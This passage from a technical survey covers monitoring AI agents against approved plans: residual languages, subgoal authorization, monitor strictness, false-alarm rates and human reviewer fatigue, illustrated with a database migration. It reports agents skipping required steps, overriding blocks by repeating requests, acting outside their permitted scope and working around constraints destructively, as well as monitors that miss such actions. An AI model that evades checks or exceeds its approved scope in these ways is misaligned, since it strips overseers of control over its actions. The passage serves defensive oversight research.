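Cirstea and colleagues accept a log if at least one run of the specification fits it, and the model checker fills in any values missing from the log. Suppose the log of Run B doesn't record which system each migration changed. The checker could then treat both migrations as staging runs, giving the trace s t s b e, which the loose version permits. A bug-finding tool can tolerate missing a violation this way, but a check on an agent's authority should require every possible reading of the log to be permitted, or treat the missing target as an error.

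### What the plan still permits after a failure

When an agent replans halfway through a run, the new plan covers only the remaining work. The monitor has to compare it with the continuations that the approved plan still permits, which form the residual language. If t is the trace so far and L is the set of permitted traces, the residual language is:

`t⁻¹L = {u : tu ∈ L}`

Suppose the agent has made the backup and run the staging migration, and the tests have failed, so the trace is b s f. The table shows which continuations each of three versions of the specification permits.

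| Continuation after b s f | Strict: b s t p e only | Strict, with b s f e added | Loose, with the extra rules |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| e (report the failure) | No | Yes | Yes |
| s t p e (repeat staging and the tests, then continue) | No | No | Yes |
| p e (change production anyway) | No | No | No |
| d s t p e (delete problem records, then try again) | No | No | No |

The retry conforms only where the specification allows repetition. The deletion never conforms, because `G ¬d` forbids it at every step of the trace. The agent may be right that duplicate records caused the failure, and a backup exists, but the engineer would have to approve a different plan before the agent could delete anything.

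The table also hides a gap in the loose version. Its rules permit t p e after the failure, so an agent could repair the script, rerun only the tests and then run the repaired script on production. The staging system would never have run that script. If r stands for a change to the script, the following rule requires a new staging run and then a passed test before production:

`G(r → ((¬t W s) ∧ (¬p W t)))`

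This rule applies only if the engineer approved repairs to the script in general. If the engineer read and approved one particular script, the specification should limit p to that script's hash, so any repair needs new approval.

Comparing the new plan with the original from the beginning would wrongly reject some plans and wrongly accept others. After b, the continuation s t p e is fine, but a monitor that ignores what has already happened would reject it for lacking a backup. If the specification allows only one production migration, the same monitor would wrongly accept a complete new run of b s t p e after b s t p, which would change production a second time.

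The trace so far may not show whether an action took effect, for example if the production migration times out. Zhou and Zhang warn that ordinary safeguards against duplicate requests may not help, because an agent can respond to a timeout by changing the arguments, splitting the request or switching tools. The service then no longer treats the second attempt as a repeat. The agent should check whether production changed before retrying, and until then the monitor should allow for both possibilities.

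### Checking each change to the plan

In October 2026 Zhu and Wang, who also designed the intent certificates described earlier, combined refinement with residual languages in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*. In their system, an agent must request permission before every change to its plan, whether it is adding a subgoal, replacing one, giving one to a sub-agent or combining several.

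The starting point is a root task contract, which the person supplies or approves. The migration plan could fill in its fields like this:

| Field | Migration example |
| :-- | :-- |
| Identifier and edition (the "epoch") | Customer table migration, first edition |
| Initial state | Old data structure, no backup |
| Permitted traces | Those that obey the ordering rules |
| Forbidden states | Production changed with no backup; customer records missing |
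| Condition for finishing | The team has received the summary |
| Resource limits | The customer table on staging and production; the team's addresses |
| Outstanding obligations | Pass the staging tests before changing production |

Each request comes with a witness, a record of the evidence that the change is acceptable. The witness also identifies the exact change, the part of the plan it belongs to, and the current versions of the policy, the relevant state and the plan. A program outside the agent then checks the following condition:

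`K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ t⁻¹L`

K_new is the set of continuations that the changed part of the plan could produce, and K_parent is the set already permitted for the larger part that contains it. Every continuation in K_new must be in K_parent and must also be allowed by what remains of the whole contract.

Because trace inclusion isn't sufficient, the program also checks that no continuation can reach a forbidden state and that the new part stays within the resource limits. An obligation may disappear only if independent evidence shows that the agent has met it. Completing the new subgoal must achieve the goal it serves, so an agent can't replace "the tests pass" with an easier target such as "the database responds".

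There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | When it applies | Migration example |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Allow | Every check passes | A second staging run that the contract permits |
| Deny | The program finds a definite violation | A new plan that skips the tests |
| Indeterminate | The program can't establish whether the change is safe | No trusted source can confirm that the backup exists |
| Reauthorize | The policy or a relevant part of the state has changed | Another team alters the customer table after the tests |

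Only "Allow" puts the change into effect. The system checks again immediately before each action, in case the facts have changed.

### Why a list of allowed actions isn't enough

Zhu and Wang illustrate the need for history with an agent that is diagnosing a failed software deployment. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review, and route customer traffic to the selected version. It must not route traffic to an unreviewed version. These two traces end with the same action:

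- Safe: select the unreviewed version, record a review, route traffic.
- Unsafe: select the unreviewed version, route traffic.

A memoryless list of allowed actions checks only the current request, so it must produce the same result both times. Allowing the routing permits the unsafe run, while blocking it also stops the safe one. Such a list can't distinguish Run A from Run B for the same reason. Zhu and Wang's system rejects the unsafe branch before the agent requests the routing, when the agent proposes a new subgoal that leaves out the review.

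### The 96 test cases

The researchers built 48 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same contract, tools and starting point, but one followed a valid plan and the other drifted outside it. Half of the pairs took the general shape of their tasks from public benchmarks. All 48 valid cases finished. The system stopped all 48 drifted cases before they reached a forbidden state, 43 with "Deny" and five with "Reauthorize". In 38 of the drifted cases, it rejected the new plan before the agent took any action that the system controls.

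The table compares the system with simpler controls on the 48 drifted cases. Every control let all the valid cases finish.

| Control | Stopped in time | Detected afterwards | Finished undetected | Reached a forbidden state |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| List of allowed actions | 4 | 0 | 44 | 33 |
| List of actions and resources for each goal | 9 | 0 | 39 | 33 |
| Check of each step's stated purpose | 9 | 0 | 39 | 33 |
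| Check of the final state | 4 | 33 | 11 | 33 |
| Check of the full trace and all continuations | 37 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Full system | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trace check is the most informative comparison. It had the permitted traces, the history so far and every proposed continuation, and it prevented every forbidden state. The 11 drifted cases it let through broke the contract in ways that didn't change the trace it examined:

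- Five expanded the resources available to the agent. A recovery step might use an allowed tool, for example, but widen its reach from one account to all of them.
- Five relied on a witness that was out of date, so the sequence of actions looked correct but the evidence for it no longer applied.
- One combined separately approved subgoals without the required evidence about how their actions could interleave. Subgoals that are safe alone can be unsafe together, like the parallel backup and migration discussed earlier.

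The researchers deliberately gave the trace check no information about resource limits, versions or combined subgoals. A trace specification that recorded each action's resources and the version of its approval could also catch some of these cases. The result therefore shows which facts a checker needs, but it doesn't show that trace checking is inherently unable to use them.

The perfect score is also limited evidence, because the researchers wrote the contracts and both versions of each case, and no language model chose the plans. The cases test whether the program applies its rules correctly, not how often real agents drift or how often the system would block a useful plan that the contract's writers hadn't anticipated.

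### Limits of the method

The system works only with a finite, structured description of the task. Its implementation stores the permitted continuations for each goal as a list of at most 256 traces, each with up to 64 actions. The loose version of the migration plan allows unlimited repetition, so someone would have to set a maximum number of retries before the system could represent it. The system labels a request that exceeds the limits "Indeterminate" and doesn't let it go ahead.

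Zhu and Wang's system requires a contract that is already in formal terms. It doesn't translate a plan from prose or determine whether one written goal implies another. Their safety proof also assumes that every relevant action passes through the system and that its model of each tool's effects is accurate. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will find an acceptable plan, so a badly confused agent could spend the whole run submitting plans that the system rejects.

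In Zhu and Wang's system, one person approves one contract, and the system rejects any attempt to combine tasks with separate approvals. Many companies need more than that. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the user, the organization that runs the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools, and note that a user may request something the organization prohibits. For the migration, the engineer might approve the plan while a separate database team controls when production may change. Zhu and Wang's system can represent that team's rule as part of the policy, but it can't represent a second person whose approval has equal standing.

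### When an approval goes stale

An approval should record which version of the plan the person accepted. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for one version and run another.

The world can also change while the plan stays the same. Suppose the staging tests pass on Friday evening, and another team adds a column to the customer table on Saturday. The trace still contains a passed test, but it is weak evidence about the current table. In Zhu and Wang's system, the change advances the version number of the relevant state. All existing witnesses become invalid, and the run stops until the program repeats its checks. The agent's own approved actions don't interrupt the run, because the system updates its records as part of each action.

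Reauthorization doesn't always require a person. If the remaining plan still satisfies the contract under the new conditions, the program can issue a new witness and let the run continue. Whoever sets up the system decides which changes also need a person's approval, and lists the relevant parts of the state. If the list includes every new customer record, the run will stop constantly, but if it omits the table's structure, the program will miss Saturday's change.

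A tool can also change, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of one that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. An approval that refers only to the tool's name would cover the new behaviour without anyone noticing, so the record should also include the tool's version. Withdrawing an approval can prevent a later action, but it doesn't cancel a request that a service has already accepted or recall information that someone has already received.

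### When to ask again

Refinement, residuals and versions together suggest when the agent may continue and when it needs the engineer.

| Change | Response |
| :-- | :-- |
| The agent fills in a detail within the approved limits | Continue and record it |
| The agent adds lookups that change nothing | Continue |
| The agent expands one step into commands whose effects the step already covers | Continue, with any new obligations such as unlocking the table |
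| The agent repeats a step that the specification allows it to repeat | Continue |
| The new plan adds a side effect, resource or recipient | Ask for approval |
| The new plan drops a required step or weakens the condition for finishing | Ask for approval |
| The new plan breaks a prohibition | Block it; only a newly approved plan can lift the ban |
| A relevant fact or policy has changed | Repeat the check, and ask if the plan no longer fits |
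| The check can't reach a decision | Ask for approval |

Whether an agent is filling in a detail or adding something new can depend on where the information came from. Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence that settles a permitted choice from authority to widen what the agent may do. The agent can use the company directory to find out who belongs to "the team". But a request in a log file to copy the summary to an outside contractor doesn't give the agent permission to add that recipient, however relevant the request looks.

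When the engineer approves a wider plan, the approval should create a new edition. In Zhu and Wang's system, this also starts a new run, and the new contract must explicitly accept any earlier actions it relies on. For the migration, the new edition could accept Friday's backup or require another one. The engineer should see what the new plan adds and removes, since a missing step is easy to overlook in a complete new list.

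### Exploring first and approving the main plan later

Some plans change because the agent had to write them before it knew enough. Zhou and Zhang propose splitting authorization into stages. The person first authorizes limited exploration. The agent then uses what it learns to look for a plan within its existing permissions, and separately requests any additional access it needs.

For the migration, the engineer could first let the agent read the structure of both databases, check the free disk space and list the available tests, without changing anything. The agent could then name the exact tests and discover that the staging server is too small, or that production contains odd records that staging lacks. The engineer would approve a more specific plan, and the agent would be less likely to have to replan after it had started making changes.

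The plan modes in commercial coding tools already put a read-only stage before approval. Zhou and Zhang propose limiting this exploration too, because reading can expose sensitive data. They also want the agent to look for plans that need less access. For example, if it can analyse records on the company's own computers, it shouldn't ask to send them to an outside service just because its first plan did. They haven't tested whether staged approval leads to safer plans or fewer interruptions.

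The engineer could also approve the backup and staging work first, and approve the production change, the most consequential step, only after seeing the test results. The engineer's decision would then replace a condition such as "if the results look fine." Someone must be available when the tests finish to give the second approval, which must refer to the tested script and the current state of the production table.

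## How stricter checks affect usefulness, overhead and human attention

A stricter check prevents more departures from an approved plan, but it also blocks more harmless actions, slows the agent down and requires the engineer to answer more questions. Whoever writes the specification controls the check's strictness through four settings.

| Setting | Loose | Strict | What the strict choice does to the migration |
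| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Order | Only the orders that matter, such as b before p | The full sequence b s t p e | Blocks the harmless Run C |
| Arguments | Any value within limits, such as any address on the team's list | One exact value, such as the hash of the tested script | Blocks a repaired script until the engineer approves it |
| Extras | Anything the rules don't forbid | Nothing the plan doesn't list | Blocks a look at the table's structure |
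| Response | Log a warning and continue | End the run | May leave the migration half finished |

The settings for order, arguments and extra actions determine which runs conform, and the response setting determines what happens after a violation. Strictness in the wrong setting can cause many false alarms without catching many deviations. *VIGIL* compares its own system with Progent, a monitor that turns a policy into a list of permitted calls. Progent flagged 47 of 80 harmless runs because they used a command, path or argument that wasn't on its list. It also missed 32 of 72 violating runs, since a list of permitted calls can't detect a skipped check. VIGIL, which examines order and values across the whole run, flagged eight of the harmless runs and missed three of the violating ones. The comparison used the kind of violations VIGIL was built to find, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

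### The AgentLTL experiments

*AgentLTL* compares different responses to the same violations. Each of its rules has a weight, and a run's compliance score depends on the weight of the rules it breaks:

`score = 1 − (weight of violated rules) / (weight of all rules)`

The rules come in six kinds, shown here with an example of each from the migration plan.

| Kind of rule | Weight | Migration example |
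| :-- | --: | :-- |
| Correct branch | 2.0 | After passed tests, the agent migrates production |
| Arguments stated in the task | 1.5 | The backup covers the customer table |
| Order of the full sequence | 4.0 | b s t p e |
| Order of one pair | 3.0 | b before p |
| Number of calls | 3.0 | No deletions |
| Exact arguments, including computed ones | 1.0 | The production script has the tested hash |

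These six rules have a total weight of 14.5. Run B breaks both order rules and scores 1 − 7/14.5, or 0.52. Run C breaks only the rule about the full sequence and scores 0.72. A run that follows the whole plan and then deletes customer records scores 0.79. The score separates Run B from Run C but, like the scores discussed earlier, ranks the run with the deletion above Run C, whose change of order is harmless. AgentLTL doesn't use this score to decide whether to allow an action. It instead checks whether the proposed call breaks an individual rule.

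The researchers tested seven open-weight models on twelve kinds of procedure, such as processing every item in a list or repeating a step until a total reaches a target. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. A correct run takes between 2 and 50 calls. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings:

- With no enforcement, the program only scored the finished run.
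- With block-and-warn, it blocked a violating call and explained why. If the model immediately repeated exactly the same call, the program let it through.
- With soft-block, it also blocked violating calls, but it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance, no enforcement | Compliance, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block | Correct answers, no enforcement | Correct answers, block-and-warn | Correct answers, soft-block |
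| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

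Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. According to the paper's text, soft-block was the worst setting for four models, but its figures show this for only three (Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6). Ending a run early lowers the score of a model that usually corrects itself later, because it no longer has the chance to recover.

Enforcement made most models' answers less accurate. Block-and-warn reduced the share of correct answers for five of the seven models, although large improvements in the other two, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised the average by two percentage points. Soft-block reduced the share for all seven.

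Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the full sequence. The researchers suggest that models often make calls in parallel when the procedure lists them one after another. Block-and-warn made this model more compliant but lowered its rate of correct answers by 23 percentage points. The prescribed order was often unnecessary for these arithmetic tasks. In the migration plan, however, backing up before the production step protects the data even when it doesn't affect whether the migration works, so a somewhat lower success rate may be worth accepting.

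Block-and-warn is unsuitable for serious rules because an agent could override a block on changing production by repeating its request. Models repeated a blocked request after about 4% of warnings about arguments and 1% of warnings about the full sequence. The researchers warn that soft-block can leave a real system in an inconsistent state by stopping in the middle of a transaction, which their arithmetic tools can't reproduce.

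The compliance score can also serve as a training signal. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 300 short procedures. Half of its reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from answering correctly and a quarter from similarity to a reference trace. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13% to 57% and compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78. The average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1.

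Some of the improvement carried over to two kinds of procedure that were kept out of training, where correct answers rose from 8% to 46% and compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. But on one procedure with nested loops, correct answers fell from six out of seven to one. The compliance score was only one of three parts of the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed. Such training could reduce how often a monitor has to intervene, but it couldn't replace the monitor, because the trained model still broke rules.

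### The cases for strictness and latitude

A strict check suits an action that nobody can undo, because correcting the agent afterwards does little good. It also suits procedures whose steps matter even when the result looks right. *AgentLTL* gives the example of a medical triage agent that skips a required check for contraindications. Its recommendation may be correct this time, but the check may matter for the next patient. Strict checks also suit payments, deletions and changes to production. Strict rules are simpler to write too, because with a fixed list nobody has to work out which other orders of the steps are harmless.

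Latitude suits work whose steps the planner can't all know in advance, such as debugging or research, especially on files that someone can restore. Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan can lead to worse results than no plan, and the most successful executor in Oota and colleagues' coding tests finished only a small share of its planned steps. A strict check can also reject good plans, as CaMeLoT does with some safe loops.

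Blocking can have side effects too. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, warn that constraints can push an agent to act in ways nobody anticipated. An agent that can't use the delete command, for example, might restore an old backup over newer records. But stricter checks don't always make an agent less useful. RefineAct gave advice about the next step when it blocked an action, and its agent became more helpful as well as safer.

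Kaptein and colleagues describe the aim as completing as many tasks as possible while keeping the expected loss from violations within an acceptable limit. A rough calculation can apply this to a single action. Suppose a question takes five minutes of the engineer's time, and repairing a production database damaged by a migration takes 16 hours, or 960 minutes. If the engineer always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when the chance that the action is wrong exceeds 5/960, or about 0.5%. For a staging migration that takes 20 minutes to redo, the threshold is 5/20, or 25%. The same doubt about the agent can therefore justify asking before the production migration but not before the staging one.

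### How false alarms add up

A rate of false alarms that seems low for one action can be high for a whole run. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless action with probability q, and the errors are independent, the share of runs of n actions with at least one false alarm is:

`1 − (1 − q)^n`

| False-alarm rate per action | 10 actions | 50 actions | 100 actions | 500 actions |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
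| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 33% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 99% |

If a check wrongly flags 0.4% of actions, a third of 100-action runs will have at least one false alarm, and at 1%, nearly two thirds will. The rate would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000 actions, to keep 95% of these runs free of false alarms.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate for Claude Code's auto mode classifier comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of recent sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a rate of 0.4% per action, false alarms alone would cause a block in 10% of sessions with about 26 actions, so the Gusto figure is weak evidence unless someone checks what the classifier blocked.

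Real errors are correlated. If a monitor's mapping is wrong for one form of the backup command, the monitor will stop every run that uses that form but not the others. Clustered errors interrupt fewer runs than the formula predicts, but they interrupt those runs repeatedly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to approve actions instead. If errors were independent and occurred on 0.4% of actions, a monitor would wrongly block three given consecutive actions only about once in 16 million times. Three false alarms in a row therefore almost certainly have a common cause, such as a misunderstanding of the task.

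Most alarms can be false even when the monitor is fairly accurate, because deviations are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a deviation, and a monitor catches 83% of deviations with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. In 100,000 actions, it catches 83 of the 100 deviations and raises about 400 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms are real. An engineer who receives all of these alarms will soon learn to expect each one to be false.

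How much a false alarm disrupts a run depends on what happens after the block. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way, so Anthropic counts a false alarm as one retry. If the program ended the run after every block, false alarms would make a third of the 100-action runs fail.

### Measuring misses and false alarms

A test has to measure both misses and false alarms, because a monitor can avoid all misses by blocking everything and all false alarms by allowing everything. One method is to build matched pairs by copying a conforming run and adding a single deviation, as Zhu and Wang did for their 48 pairs of changed plans. If the monitor gives the two runs different verdicts, the deviation must be the cause.

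| Conforming run | Deviating run | What the pair tests |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| The backup finishes before the production migration | The same backup comes afterwards | Order |
| The agent backs up the customer table | The agent backs up the orders table | Arguments |
| The tests pass before production | The tests fail before production | Results |
| A database script counts customer records | A database script deletes some | Mapping and prohibitions |

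The miss rate is the share of deviating runs that the monitor allows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of conforming runs that it flags. The tester should also count errors per action, because the formula above uses that rate. The conforming runs should include harmless variations such as Run C, extra lookups and retries. If they all looked like Run A, a monitor that enforced the exact sequence would appear to have no false alarms.

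A checker can make no errors on a small test even if its true error rate is substantial. If it catches all 48 deviating runs in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it raises false alarms on fewer than one action in 2,000 would require testing about 6,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the permission checks in three commercial coding agents approve actions outside the permitted scope and how often they block permitted ones. It used 128 operations tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had designed them to test Claude Code's classifier. The tasks leave limits unstated. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning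 that only the user's own files may be deleted. In the original runs, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones.

The researchers then replayed the recorded actions without executing them, once with the original requests and once with an added sentence that stated the permitted scope.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
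| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope reduced both misses and false alarms, whereas making a monitor stricter usually reduces misses but causes more false alarms. In most cases the checkers had lacked the rule they needed, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. The agents also behaved better when the limits were stated, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so those limits were complete and correct, but the limits in a real plan may not be. Even so, the result suggests that naming the exact table, script and recipients in the plan is a better first step than making the monitor stricter.

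The study also shows why measuring only one type of error is misleading. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's checker with a stronger model, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but false blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions. The stronger model had refused to answer in every check that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's default checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs, so tests of a model-based checker should be repeated.

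Like explicit limits, examples seem to help such checkers. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) compares models that check actions against a written policy. Given only definitions of the rules, eleven of the twelve models caught 79–89% of violations and wrongly flagged 1.1–3.0% of harmless cases. With examples added, the same eleven caught 96–99% and wrongly flagged 0.3–1.5%. Even with examples, false alarms would interrupt 23–78% of 100-action runs if those rates applied to every action.

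### Where the overhead comes from

Writing the specification takes the most human effort. *AgentLTL* notes that experts have to write the rules for real procedures but doesn't measure how long this takes. A model can draft the rules quickly. In *VIGIL*, one model call translates the policy in 4.05 seconds, out of 4.38 seconds for each run. A company can save and reuse the translated rules, but a person still has to confirm that they match the plan.

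Checking formal rules adds little time. *VIGIL*'s solver takes 0.27 seconds to check a whole recorded run, and ContrAgent takes about a millisecond or less to check a single event, so these figures don't show which system is faster. *SARC* (2026), which describes a framework for governing agents, estimates that simple checks on values and identities take from microseconds to a few milliseconds.

Asking another model to judge an action is much slower than using fixed rules and a small statistical classifier. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) measures both methods on the same runs, which have two actions on average. The rules and classifier add less than 0.01 seconds per run, while a model judge takes 1.2 seconds per action, or 2.4 seconds per run. The full system uses the judge only for the 3.1% of actions that the faster checks can't settle, which reduces the average to 0.073 seconds per run. *SARC*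 advises against using a second model to approve actions because that model roughly doubles the time per step and can be as unpredictable as the agent.

Extra model calls also cost money, because providers charge by the token, a unit of text. Claude Code limits this cost by running its classifier in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go to a second stage that reasons at length. Adding the second stage cuts the share of harmless actions wrongly flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

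Retries can take longer than the checks themselves. Block-and-warn added about six tool calls per run for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about ten for Gemma-4-26B. Each retry requires another response from the agent's model, which usually takes seconds. A fast monitor with many false alarms can therefore delay an agent more than a slow but accurate one.

### Human attention

A strict check that refers doubtful actions to a person depends on that person reading the request. In the largest published test, which Anthropic described in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. A classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved,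 and in six the tester rejected a command that the classifier had allowed.

Testers also became less attentive as requests accumulated, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working on someone else's code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged, so engineers responsible for a production database may be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product while preparing to make it the default.

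The classifier checks whether an action is risky and whether the user's messages authorize it, whereas a plan monitor checks whether the action is the next one in an approved plan. The classifier's input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, so it can't detect whether the staging tests passed. Its 17% miss rate in Anthropic's March 2026 tests comes from nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

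A checker can also approve an action it considers poorly authorized because it considers the risk acceptable. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorization and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. For most of these approvals, it gave the reason that the action's effects were limited or reversible. A plan monitor would have to treat out-of-scope actions as deviations however small the harm, although it could respond with a warning.

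People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single requests, given that they rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single requests, as mentioned earlier. But people may reject a plan to ask for improvements, and most single requests are probably harmless, so the gap doesn't prove that people are better at finding dangerous steps in plans. Part of the gap may also come from how agents present the two. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans are among the most informative things users are asked to approve, whereas most products show a raw command on a single line.

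Too many approval requests can lead people to switch the checks off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. The way users reviewed actions contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make the effect clear, as when a user approved a command without seeing what the script it launched would do.

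Users who turn on automatic approval can still be paying attention. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They appear to watch the work as a whole instead of judging every request.

Letting users write their own rules didn't solve the problem in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 non-programmers supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

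| Who decides | Excess actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| The user, for every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model, which refers doubtful actions to the user | 54% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The user's own rules: allow, ask or never | 40% | 10.9 | 129 s |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excess actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with its own rules, so assignment wasn't fully random. The study is still relevant to the default of referring unlisted actions with side effects to the engineer, because that default protects nothing if the engineer approves whatever appears.

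Asking a human to approve fewer actions can be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who gets tired, and Anthropic's figures can be used to illustrate it roughly. Suppose one of a run's 100 actions, chosen at random, is dangerous, and the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the monitor asks about every action, the reviewer has an 11% chance of catching the dangerous one. If it asks about only ten actions, with a 90% chance of including the dangerous one, the reviewer's chance is 15%. Both chances are low, which is a reason to block clear violations automatically instead of asking about them.

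In the earlier production migration example, if the engineer would notice only 17% of wrong actions, the five-minute question prevents less harm, so the threshold for asking rises from 0.5% to about 3%. A clearer request could lower the threshold again.

### Setting strictness by reversibility and harm

The following procedure makes a check strict only where a mistake would be costly:

1. For each action in the plan, decide whether someone could undo it and what the worst harm would be.
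2. For each harmful or irreversible action, list what must happen first. Leave the rest of the order free.
3. Require exact arguments where a wrong value would cause harm, and set limits elsewhere.
4. Allow lookups that change nothing and expose nothing, and hold any other unlisted action for the engineer.
5. Choose the mildest response that prevents the harm. Log mistakes that are easy to reverse, and block those the agent can correct. Ask the engineer only when the decision needs a person's judgment.
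6. Replay matched pairs, count the expected questions per run, and adjust the rules that cause the errors.

Applied to the migration plan, the procedure gives these settings.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Rule | Response |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Backup (b) | Yes | The customer table, at any time before production | Block production until the backup succeeds |
| Staging migration (s) | Yes | Staging only, with up to three attempts | Log each retry, and ask before a fourth attempt |
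| Tests (t or f) | Yes | The named tests, after the latest staging migration | Block production until they pass |
| Production migration (p) | Only by restoring the backup, which loses newer data | After b, s and t, with exactly the script that was tested | Block violations, and ask the engineer to confirm even a conforming call |
| Email (e) | No | Only the team's addresses, with free wording | Block other recipients, and remind the agent if it tries to finish without sending |
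| Deletion (d) | Only in part | Never | Block, and alert the engineer after a second attempt |

Runs A and C each involve one question to a person, just before the production migration. The monitor blocks Run B without asking anyone and sends the agent an instruction to make the backup. The question should show when the backup finished, which tests passed and what has changed since the engineer approved the plan, because the raw command contains none of this. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production, even when its classifier is running.

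The monitor needs a separate rule for ending the run. It can stop the agent safely at almost any point before the production migration starts. After that, stopping could leave customers locked out of a half-converted table, so the monitor should first let the agent finish the migration or restore the old structure.

The settings should depend on the circumstances. If the engineer ran the same plan on a disposable copy of the database, with no real customers and no connection to production, recovering from a mistake would take only as long as making another copy. The monitor could then log most violations instead of blocking them, and the agent could change the target database without asking anyone.
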